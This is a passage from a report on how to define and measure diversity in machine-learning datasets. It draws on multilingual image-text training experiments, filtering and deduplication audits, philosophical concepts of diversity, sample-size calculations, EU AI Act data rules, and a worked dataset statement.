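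The team also tested how much regional information the image embeddings contain by fitting a simple classifier to predict the country of a GeoDE photograph, with up to 25 training pictures per country. The classifier was right 23% of the time with embeddings from the English-only models and 37% with those from the global ones. A curator who measures variety with an English-only model's embeddings may therefore miss some of the regional variety in a dataset.

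### The order of training

The same team then trained models on both English and translated global data, in different orders and proportions. Each model trained for the same total time.

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Translated global only | 49.5 | 68.2 |
| English, then global for the last sixth | 46.2 | 68.5 |
| Global, then English for the last sixth | 45.9 | 70.3 |
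| Mixed throughout, five parts English to one part global | 46.4 | 70.3 |

Training on English data last restored the ImageNet score and kept about two points of the gain on landmarks. Training on global data last gave about the same landmark score, but ImageNet accuracy fell almost to the level of the model trained only on global data. The last dataset strongly affects the final model, so each dataset's overall share of the training data doesn't fully describe what the model learned from.

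Mixing the data throughout did as well as the better of the two orders, but it requires training a new model. A developer who already has a global model can add a short English stage with less than a twelfth as much training. Two points on the landmark test correspond to about 31 photographs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Across more than 40 models, Pouget and colleagues found that higher scores on the culturally diverse tests generally came with lower scores on the Western ones.

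### Translated captions in a smaller pool

In the same year, Nguyen and colleagues found that broader data improved both kinds of test. They started from 128 million raw pairs in DataComp, a benchmark that keeps the training method fixed and varies only the choice of data. They translated every caption into English and scored the pairs again with a filtering model. After translation, most of the best-scoring pairs were ones whose captions were not originally in English. The selections before and after translation shared only about two-thirds of their images.

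Training on both selections together produced the study's headline gain of 2.0 points on ImageNet, raising accuracy from 31.6% with the best selection based on the original captions to 33.6%. The study's 4.2-point gain on GeoDE comes from a different comparison, between the top 30% of pairs chosen by translated captions and the top 30% chosen by original ones. GeoDE accuracy rose in all six regions, with the largest gain in Africa, at 5.5 points, followed by Europe.

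Translating the captions without choosing new images lowered ImageNet accuracy to 30.4%, probably because machine translation adds errors. The benefit therefore came from the images selected using the new scores. A selection based on original captions, enlarged to the size of the combined set, also did worse, so the number of pairs alone doesn't explain the gain.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the non-English pairs differed from the English ones. Given only an image, a simple classifier predicted whether the caption was in English with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The captions also differed in content after translation. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, two random samples of translated non-English captions scored 0.96, while translated English and translated non-English captions scored 0.62.

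The gain in Africa is hard to attribute to pictures of Africa, because only a small part of the new data was in African languages. Training on pictures of stoves or houses from many places may have made the model less dependent on how these things look in English-speaking countries.

### A hundred billion pairs

Whereas the 2024 experiments changed the mix of languages, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, kept the mix the same and changed the number of distinct image-text pairs. They collected 100 billion pairs without filtering for language or quality, and drew random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion. Every model in the main comparison trained on 100 billion examples in total, so training on the 10-billion subset used each pair ten times. The table gives the largest model's error rates as percentages.

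| Test | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| GeoDE, naming the object | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| Landmarks | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| GeoDE, guessing the country | 50.2 | 47.6 |
| Dollar Street, guessing the country | 59.1 | 53.7 |

Wang and colleagues found no significant change on the standard benchmarks as a whole (*p* = 0.9), but a significant improvement on the culturally diverse ones (*p* = 0.002). The largest gains were in guessing where someone took a picture. Accuracy in naming everyday objects improved much less, and the already low error on GeoDE left little room for improvement.

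The random subsets had almost the same group shares as the full collection, but the counts differed tenfold. Telugu, for example, made up 0.036% of the data, or about 3.6 million pairs out of 10 billion and 36 million out of 100 billion. As with minimum counts, a proportional dataset can serve small groups better by growing. Matching images with captions also improved more in rare languages than in common ones.

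More data didn't correct every imbalance. When the researchers had the models label random ImageNet pictures "male" or "female", the models chose "male" about 85% of the time at every scale. Wang and colleagues write that performance gaps between groups shrank, which is true of the regions in GeoDE. But the income gap on Dollar Street changed by less than a point between 10 and 100 billion pairs, and it grew in one of the three model sizes.

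They also trained models on 5 billion English pairs chosen by a CLIP filter. These models did best on Western benchmarks but worse on the culturally diverse ones. A second filter had a similar effect, even though the team had trained it on the multilingual web data.

### Does the loss in English disappear with larger models?

Researchers call the competition between languages the "curse of multilinguality". *Babel-ImageNet* (2023) defines it as a trade-off in which, with fixed model capacity, representing some languages better means representing others worse. If that is right, a large enough model should not have this trade-off.

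Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, tested this with a method for curating web pairs in more than 300 languages. For each language, they compiled a list of concepts from sources such as Wikipedia and counted how many captions mentioned each one. If a concept has $n_c$ matches, the method keeps each match with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{t}{n_c}\right)$$

where *t* is a threshold. With the English threshold of 170,000, a concept with 17 million matches keeps about 1% of them, and one with 1,000 matches keeps them all. This makes common concepts less dominant, so the result covers rare concepts better than a proportional sample of the same size would. It sets no quota for languages, and English made up about 44% of the data.

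The threshold has to suit each language. A small test model reached 67.5% accuracy on ImageNet with English data alone. With data from all languages, accuracy was 61.1% when every language used the English threshold, and 64.7% when the threshold was adjusted so that rare concepts had the same share of matches in every language. Using the English threshold for every language therefore caused more than half of the apparent loss in accuracy from including other languages.

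The main experiment compared two model sizes, L and the larger H. The "worldwide" data include English.

| Size | Data | Pairs seen | ImageNet | Average of 26 English tasks | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | English | 13 billion | 79.5 | 69.5 | |
| L | Worldwide | 29 billion | 78.8 | 67.2 | |
| H | English | 13 billion | 80.4 | 72.6 | 52.8 |
| H | Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5 | 71.1 | 65.8 |
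| H | Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3 | 74.5 | 69.0 |

For the models that processed 29 billion worldwide pairs in training, 44% of the pairs, or about 13 billion, were in English. The English-only models processed about as many, so the other languages were added without reducing the amount of English data. The L model still lost accuracy in English while the H model gained, which suggests that the L model's capacity was limited. English data also helped with the other languages. In a test with captions in 36 languages, the H model found the right caption 64.3% of the time after training on worldwide data and 59.9% after training on the non-English part alone.

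Chuang and colleagues conclude that the curse results from insufficient scale. This conclusion needs a comparison with an English-only H model that also saw 29 billion pairs, which their experiment lacks. Without it, we can't rule out that some of the gain in English came from longer training. Such a model might not have gained much, though, because it would have seen each English pair about 12 times instead of five. When both H models saw 13 billion pairs, the one trained on worldwide data scored 0.9 points lower on ImageNet. Training it 2.3 times as long removed the loss, but a developer with a fixed training budget would still face it.

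Other comparisons support the same conclusion, but they vary more than the data. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) used CLIP models to score English captions. Larger models trained on more data agreed better with human ratings, even when the data were multilingual. *Clipstral* (2026) presents a multilingual model from Mistral AI with 1.24 billion parameters. Among open models with up to 4 billion parameters, it was the best at finding images and videos from text. In image classification, only an English-centric model about twice its size did better. A multilingual model can therefore be competitive without being very large. But the models differ in design and training as well as in language, so the comparison can't show how much covering more languages lowers performance.

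MetaCLIP 2 still performs worse in low-resource languages. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) tested it on finding the right caption for each of 1,000 images. It succeeded for 86.5% of images in German, 49.4% in Hindi and 39.9% in Filipino. A calibrated version reached 52.7% in Filipino without losing accuracy in German, so some of the gap can be closed without a new dataset. Scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable. The model scored only 69.4% in English, and Pouget and colleagues found that English captions in this collection tend to be less detailed than the others.

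That collection, Crossmodal-3600, is also a poor test of cultural breadth, which a model can lack even if it handles many languages. Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference on it between English-only and global models when the captions were in English. Tourists probably took most of its non-Western photographs, and 12 of the 100 pictures from the Arab world show cars.

### What quality filters and deduplication remove

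The effect of a quality score on different groups is harder to predict than that of a language filter. Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024) audited CLIP filtering in DataComp in *Who's in and who's out?*. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, the filter was more likely to keep data related to Western countries than data related to other countries.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined a different kind of score, a model's prediction of how beautiful people will find a picture. Developers used this score to choose training data for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Researchers commonly use a threshold of 6.5 to mark high-quality images. Pictures whose captions mentioned women passed this threshold more often than chance would predict, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people passed less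 often. Among the captions of pictures that passed, 15,706 mentioned women, 102 contained "gay" or "gays", and none contained "non-binary".

The same researchers scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and 177 reached the threshold. Those 177 included none of the 6,191 images of art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and none of the 13,054 images of Islamic art. But none of the 30,011 Greek and Roman images reached it either, so the score must partly reflect a preference for paintings and photographs over sculpture and other objects. The people whose ratings were used to train the model were mostly English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

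Deduplication can widen accuracy gaps between social groups, even though it seems more neutral because it only removes repetition. SemDeDup, a widely used method, selects for spread by embedding every image with a CLIP model, grouping near-identical images, and keeping one from each group. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used it to remove half of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs, and trained a CLIP model on the rest. Performance on standard tests barely changed, but accuracy gaps between men and women grew. Gaps by skin tone and age grew in some cases and shrank in others.

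If a photograph of a male doctor and one of a female doctor have very similar embeddings, SemDeDup keeps only one. It chooses the image furthest from the centre of its cluster, but earlier tests showed that a random choice works about as well, so FairDeDup changes the selection rule to improve representation. It uses text descriptions of 110 combinations of attributes such as gender, age and skin tone, and tracks how well the images kept so far match each description. From the next group of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the least represented description.

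FairDeDup balances demographic groups separately within each cluster of similar pictures, so extra pictures of female nurses can't make up for missing pictures of female doctors. Compared with SemDeDup, it reduced the differences between groups in nearly all the cases that Slyman and colleagues tested. Standard performance stayed about the same because the images in each cluster were close substitutes for each other. However, the method relies on a CLIP model to classify the people in a picture, and it can only protect groups that someone has listed.

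### Extra coverage or competition for capacity?

Cultural breadth may add coverage that helps everywhere, or it may compete with English data for limited training time and model capacity. Nguyen and colleagues provide the best evidence for the first reading of these results, and Pouget and colleagues for the second. English-only data gave the worst ImageNet result of the main selections in Nguyen's study (28.3%) and the best in Pouget's (70.4%).

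The results probably conflict because the teams had different amounts of good English data. In the DataComp experiment, the English-only selection contained 16 million pairs, and training used each one eight times. The combined selection contained 51.2 million pairs, and training used each one 2.5 times. A new photograph from Turkey or Japan probably adds more than an eighth repetition of the same English pair. When Nguyen and colleagues trained ten times longer, which meant far more repetition, the gain on ImageNet grew from 2.0 to 4.2 points. Pouget and colleagues drew on a collection of billions of pairs, so a foreign pair was more likely to replace an English one that was still useful.

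On this account, broader data improve accuracy even on Western tests when good English data are scarce, or when the developer can add foreign data and enlarge the model to match. They lower accuracy on those tests when English data are plentiful and the training budget is fixed. This is consistent with the result from Wang and colleagues, who found that after 10 billion pairs, further data brought little improvement on Western tests. A developer at that scale therefore loses less accuracy on those tests by using additional training for broader data.

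The benefits also varied across benchmarks. When the H model was trained on 13 billion worldwide pairs instead of 13 billion English ones, its accuracy rose by 13 points on landmarks and 0.9 points on GeoDE, and stayed at 37.2% on Dollar Street. Broader data help most with things that are specific to a place. A model can't name a tower that its training data never named, but it can learn to recognize a chair in Lagos from pictures of chairs in London because they look much alike. Broader data also don't guarantee variety within a place, since Basu and colleagues found that countries with more pictures didn't necessarily have more varied ones.

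These experiments provide little evidence about egalitarian diversity, because nearly all of them compare datasets with and without an English filter, or datasets of different sizes. When the researchers removed the filter, they mostly kept languages in the proportions found on the web. Those proportions don't match the world's population, so even the global datasets are representative only of the web.

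The closest test of changing languages' shares of the data is a smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues. Seven rare languages together made up 0.8% of the data, and the team repeated their examples until each language made up 1%. Telugu examples then appeared about 28 times as often in training, and Maori examples about 1,000 times as often. The model became considerably better at matching images with captions in the rare languages and slightly worse in the common ones, and its average over all languages rose. This agrees with the earlier allocation formula, which usually gives small groups more than a proportional share. But English still made up about a third of the data. Equal shares for the 36 languages in the test would have cut English to less than 3%, and none of these teams trained a model on such a mix.

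## Which concept of diversity suits which purpose?

A curator cannot learn from the experiments so far which group shares to aim for, because that depends on what the dataset is for. Philosophers have defended each concept of diversity for different reasons, but they were mostly thinking of people who deliberate together, and only some of their reasons apply to a collection of photographs or medical records.

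### Reasons for each concept

The usual ethical reason for egalitarian diversity is that everyone should be able to participate equally. The epistemic reason is that people with different backgrounds tend to notice different things. Steel and colleagues discuss a model by Hong and Page in which each problem solver has a few methods of searching for a solution. Group members take turns improving a shared answer until nobody can improve it. Under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group does better than a group of the best individual solvers. The model is about variety in methods, so it supports demographic variety only if demographic groups differ in how they approach the problem.

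Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe another benefit that doesn't depend on this. People in homogeneous groups tend to assume that the others already know what they know, and they feel pressure to agree. People in mixed groups share more information and check each other's claims more carefully.

The main ethical reason for representative diversity is democratic legitimacy. There can also be an epistemic reason, if the distribution of opinion in the reference population reflects the evidence. Steel and colleagues mention the criticism that journalists give climate scientists and climate sceptics equal attention. Coverage in proportion to opinion among climate scientists would give a more accurate picture, but coverage in proportion to opinion among the general public might not.

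The ethical case for normic diversity rests on social justice and inclusion. The epistemic case comes from standpoint theory, which holds that marginalised people can come to understand unjust institutions better than those who benefit from them. For example, in a field dominated by white men, a panel of women might produce better proposals for addressing sexual harassment than a panel of white men would. Standpoint theorists add that belonging to a marginalised group doesn't automatically bring this understanding, and that whether it exists in a given case is an empirical question.

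### Which reasons apply to data

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga call the epistemic reasons for diversity "less relevant" to the people recorded in a dataset, because those people aren't trying to find anything out. The dataset affects the result only through the algorithm and the processing before and after it. Appearing in a photograph doesn't let people share information or correct each other's mistakes. It also gives them no say in how a company uses the model, so the democratic reason is weak here too.

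Some of the reasons still apply in a different form. A random sample reflects a population's proportions whether or not its members deliberate, so the statistical case for representative diversity remains. Variety still helps because a model learns little about kinds of examples it lacks, but this is a reason to include enough examples of each kind, not equal shares. The argument from justice applies if a group's data are missing or poor because of past exclusion.

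Standpoint theory may apply better to text than to images, because an essay by a disabled person might contain insight into how institutions treat disabled people, while an X-ray of that person does not.

All the original reasons can apply to the people who label the data. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga give the example of labelling hate speech in Spanish, where offensive terms vary between countries. If people are best at judging their own dialect, the mix of labellers should match the mix of dialects, which is representative diversity. If the targets of hate speech recognise it better than others do, that is a normic reason to recruit more of them, although the work may be more distressing for them. The benefits of sharing information arise only if the labellers talk to each other, which crowdworkers often don't.

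Even a representative pool of labellers can produce unrepresentative labels, depending on how curators combine their labels. Nguyen and Ploeger warn that using only the majority's label can exclude minority perspectives. Suppose 20% of labellers belong to a group that sees certain comments as hateful, everyone else disagrees, and five randomly chosen labellers vote on each comment. The majority would label these comments hateful only about 6% of the time.

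### Testing a model

To estimate a model's average performance in a population, a curator needs a test set with representative diversity and coverage in the sense of distribution matching. Suppose a model mislabels 5% of photographs from group A and 20% from group B, and 90% of the photographs in the population come from A. The model's average error in the population is 6.5%. A test set with equal numbers of photographs from each group would give 12.5%, unless the curator weights the results to match the population.

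Comparing groups calls for something closer to egalitarian diversity, with a minimum count for each group. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the model's accuracies on the two groups, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a_A(1-a_A)}{n_A} + \frac{a_B(1-a_B)}{n_B}}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of test examples. If both accuracies are about 90%, a proportional test set of 900 and 100 gives a 95% margin of error of 6.2 percentage points for the difference. With 500 from each group it is 3.7 points.

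Equal group sizes are best only when the total is fixed, since discarding examples from the larger group loses precision here too. The minimum number of examples per group matters more than balance, and it has to be much higher than the rule of thumb of 30, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 90% and 85% accuracy at the 5% significance level, a curator needs about 680 examples from each group. Comparing all six pairs of four groups with the same overall risk of a false alarm takes about 1,050 examples per group.

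However many there are, the examples from each group should still match that group's own population.

### Training a model that must serve every group

For training, coverage is best defined as a minimum number of examples for each group and for each important combination of groups and conditions. Neither equal nor proportional shares are best in general, as the earlier calculations showed.

*Designing Data* (Hopkins, Hohman and colleagues, 2023) recommends writing down the expected distributions before collecting data and comparing the dataset with them as it grows. After training a first model, the curator looks for examples that are unusual in the model's learned features. The method fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to those features and scores each example by its log-likelihood, which is low in sparsely populated regions. A low score can mean that an example is rare, difficult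 or a faulty recording, so a person has to check.

The test case was a model that uses a phone's motion sensors to recognise how people hold the phone while typing. Models trained on data collected this way generalised better across combinations of groups than models trained on less targeted datasets of similar size.

The scores can only flag examples that somebody has already collected. Hopkins and colleagues interviewed 24 people who worked on machine learning at a large technology company and heard about users who avoided a system because they had problems with it, and so were missing from its data.

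Most evidence that imbalance harms a group doesn't show whether a training set needs normic diversity. It comes from datasets in which the smaller group is also marginalised, so it can't separate the effect of small numbers from that of social status. Steel and colleagues find the same ambiguity in research on teams. Some studies found that adding women caused more discord in mostly male groups than in balanced ones, but this could be due to homogeneity or to male dominance, and only a comparison with mostly female groups could distinguish the two. Larrazabal and colleagues made this kind of comparison with chest X-rays, and the model's performance fell for whichever sex was missing from the training data. This suggests setting a minimum count for every group the model will serve, whether or not it is marginalised.

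### Correcting for past exclusion

Past exclusion is the best reason to use a normic concept of diversity. A group that was excluded may have too few records, have misleading records, or be missing from collections that other people see. Adding more examples doesn't solve all of these problems.

If there are too few records, a curator can combine concepts of diversity. Steel and colleagues describe citizens' panels in British Columbia on storing human tissue for research. The organisers roughly matched the census but over-represented First Nations people and people with genetic or chronic disabilities, because the policy might affect them disproportionately. They included at least two participants from each group. A dataset can likewise match the population's proportions but set a higher minimum for an excluded group. The added examples should also vary widely within the group, since 200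 near-identical photographs would do little to fill the gap.

More records don't help if they are misleading. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite a healthcare algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how much care they needed. Because of racial disparities in access to care and spending, it underestimated the needs of Black patients. A model trained on thousands more Black patients with the same kind of cost data would estimate cost more precisely but still underestimate need. To fix this, the developers would have to predict something other than cost.

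When people see the collection itself, as with image search results, a group's presence matters regardless of any effect on a model. *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues, 2020) develops measures for this situation. It uses "heterogeneity" for variety in any characteristic, which includes geometric diversity, and "diversity" only for attributes linked to differences in social power, such as gender and race. A selection is more diverse in this sense when it is closer to a target distribution.

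For each attribute *a*, the designer sets a lower bound $l_a$ and an upper bound $u_a$ on its share of the selection, $s_a$, and computes a presence score

$$\text{Presence}_a = f(s_a,\, l_a,\, u_a)$$

In the simplest version, a group scores 1 if its share of the selection reaches its lower bound and 0 otherwise. The designer then combines the scores by taking their average, minimum or maximum. Suppose B and C are marginalised groups with lower bounds of 20% each. A selection with 70% from A, 20% from B and 10% from C scores 1 for B and 0 for C, so the average is 0.5 and the minimum is 0.

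This formula is normic only if the designer chooses targets that favour groups with less power, although Fazelpour and De-Arteaga present it as a rare example of a normic measure. Equal targets make it egalitarian, and targets taken from a population make it representative.

Mitchell and colleagues also define inclusion, which measures how well a selection represents a particular person. Someone searching for hairstyles might hope to see hair like their own. They show how inclusion differs from diversity using pictures of construction workers. The men appear in realistic, modern scenes, while the women are historical figures, toys, clip art or passive bystanders. Both genders are present, so counting them would miss the problem. A model trained on such pictures could learn little about real women in construction.

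In an online survey to test the measures, people compared sets of stock photographs for eight occupations, giving 491 valid responses. Sets designed to be both diverse and inclusive were chosen most often as more diverse and as more inclusive, and sets designed to be neither were chosen least often. But people rated sets designed to be diverse but not inclusive as more inclusive than diverse, so they didn't separate the two ideas as cleanly as the formulas do. The survey measured how people perceive a selection, and it provides no evidence about training data.

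### An objection to the normic concept

A collection can score highly on a normic measure even if few people would call it diverse, such as one drawn only from one marginalised group. In the example above, a selection that is half B and half C scores 1 for both groups although it contains nobody from A. A high score also doesn't show that a dataset corrects any exclusion. Arrest records may contain a large share of a marginalised group because the police arrest its members more often, and a measure based on the share outside the norm would count this as diversity.

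Someone also has to decide which group is the norm, and this is a value judgement. The norm can change with the setting. Steel and colleagues note that a British nursing student is culturally diverse in Sweden, and a Swedish one is in Britain. A single norm may make little sense for a dataset covering 60 countries.

The bounds used by Mitchell and colleagues partly address the objection. Adding a 20% lower bound for A would reduce A's score to 0 in the half-and-half selection, lowering the average from 1 to 0.67 and the minimum from 1 to 0. But the designer must still justify the bounds. The normic concept therefore works best as an adjustment to another concept, for a named group whose exclusion is documented. On its own, it gives a curator no reason to stop increasing that group's share.

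### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets data requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes some systems used in recruitment and medical devices. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, data for training, validation and testing must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and take into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use.

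The wording of Article 10 is closest to representative diversity, with the people on whom the system will be used as the reference population, but it requires neither proportional shares nor a minimum count. It also requires providers to look for possible biases and gaps in the data, which may mean collecting more examples of a small group. A provider can meet the requirements with a combination of datasets, so it could add a separate collection for a group that the main dataset covers poorly. The word "sufficiently" leaves room for both a proportional dataset and one that over-represents small groups, as long as the provider can justify the choice.

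These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The requirements were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Those standards might eventually contain the numbers that the law lacks.

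The same regulation affects how curators can measure group shares. Its new Article 4a lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Providers would therefore benefit from recording the group counts and test results before deleting the labels.

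In health care, the STANDING Together recommendations, an international consensus published in 2024, focus on transparency. They call for dataset creators to document which groups are represented and which are missing, and for developers to check how models perform for groups at risk of harm. They don't prescribe proportional shares or minimum counts.

### How curators describe diversity

Many curators don't explain what they mean by a diverse dataset. Zhao's review covered 135 datasets from papers available by September 2022 whose abstracts mentioned diversity or bias. Curators explicitly justified the need for diverse data in only 52.9% of cases, and in 74.8% they didn't discuss the limitations of their collection methods. Of 21 datasets recorded in real-world settings, 13 lacked details about who recorded the data, where, and when. Even curators who claimed the same kind of diversity measured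 it differently. For example, one dataset had nine weather categories and another had three.

Almost half of the papers (48.5%) evaluated their dataset by training or testing a model on it. Zhao objects that a model's score can rise for reasons unrelated to diversity, for example because the model has learned a shortcut.

The documentation for Segment Anything, a collection of 11 million images from Meta, is relatively good but still leaves questions open. Segment Anything defines geographic diversity by the country where a picture was taken and that country's income level. Meta inferred the country from place names in captions, so "Georgia" could mean the country or the American state. Zhao also notes that country labels hide differences within a country, and that the documentation leaves unclear whether the variety of objects came from instructions to photographers or from the size of the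 collection.

In 2025, Nguyen and Ploeger still found that researchers rarely explain what they mean by data diversity, though their opinion paper draws on Zhao's work and doesn't provide a new count. They recommend stating which component of diversity a measure captures, and borrow three from ecology: richness (the number of categories), evenness (the balance between them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Adding web pages to a dataset might raise the number of languages while making their shares less even, so whether the dataset is "more diverse" depends on the component. They also warn against optimising a diversity measure blindly, since a dataset can score well and still contain irrelevant texts.

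### A worked dataset statement

A curator can avoid most of this ambiguity with a short statement. The example below is for the 10,000 labelled photographs from the start of this report, with invented details. Of the model's expected users, 60% live in region A, 25% in B, 13% in C and 2% in D. The curator uses 7,000 photographs for training and 3,000 for testing.

A proportional training set would contain only 140 photographs from D. The curator raises this to 500, because accuracy in a pilot study improved little beyond that number, and divides the remaining 6,500 among the other regions in proportion to their number of users. The test set needs about 680 photographs from each region to detect a five-point gap in accuracy between two regions, so the curator rounds up to 700.

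| Item | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Serve users in every region | Estimate average accuracy and compare regions |
| Attribute | Photographer's home region, as reported by the photographer | The same |
| Concept of diversity | Representative, with a minimum for each region | Nearly egalitarian in raw counts, representative after weighting |
| Reference population | People with a camera phone in the countries where the company will offer the model, not only its current users | The same |
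| Measure | Photographs per region; fraction to replace to match the population | Photographs per region; effective sample size for the population |
| Threshold | At least 500 per region; at most 10% to replace | At least 700 per region; effective size of at least 1,500 |
| Result for A, B, C, D | 3,980, 1,658, 862, 500; 5% to replace | 900, 700, 700, 700; effective size about 1,950 |
| Coverage of other features | At least 50 photographs for each combination of region, indoors or outdoors, and day or night | Random selection within each region, to match that region's distribution |
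| Known limits | No minimum for communities within a region | Too small to test all six pairs of regions at once with the same overall risk of a false alarm |
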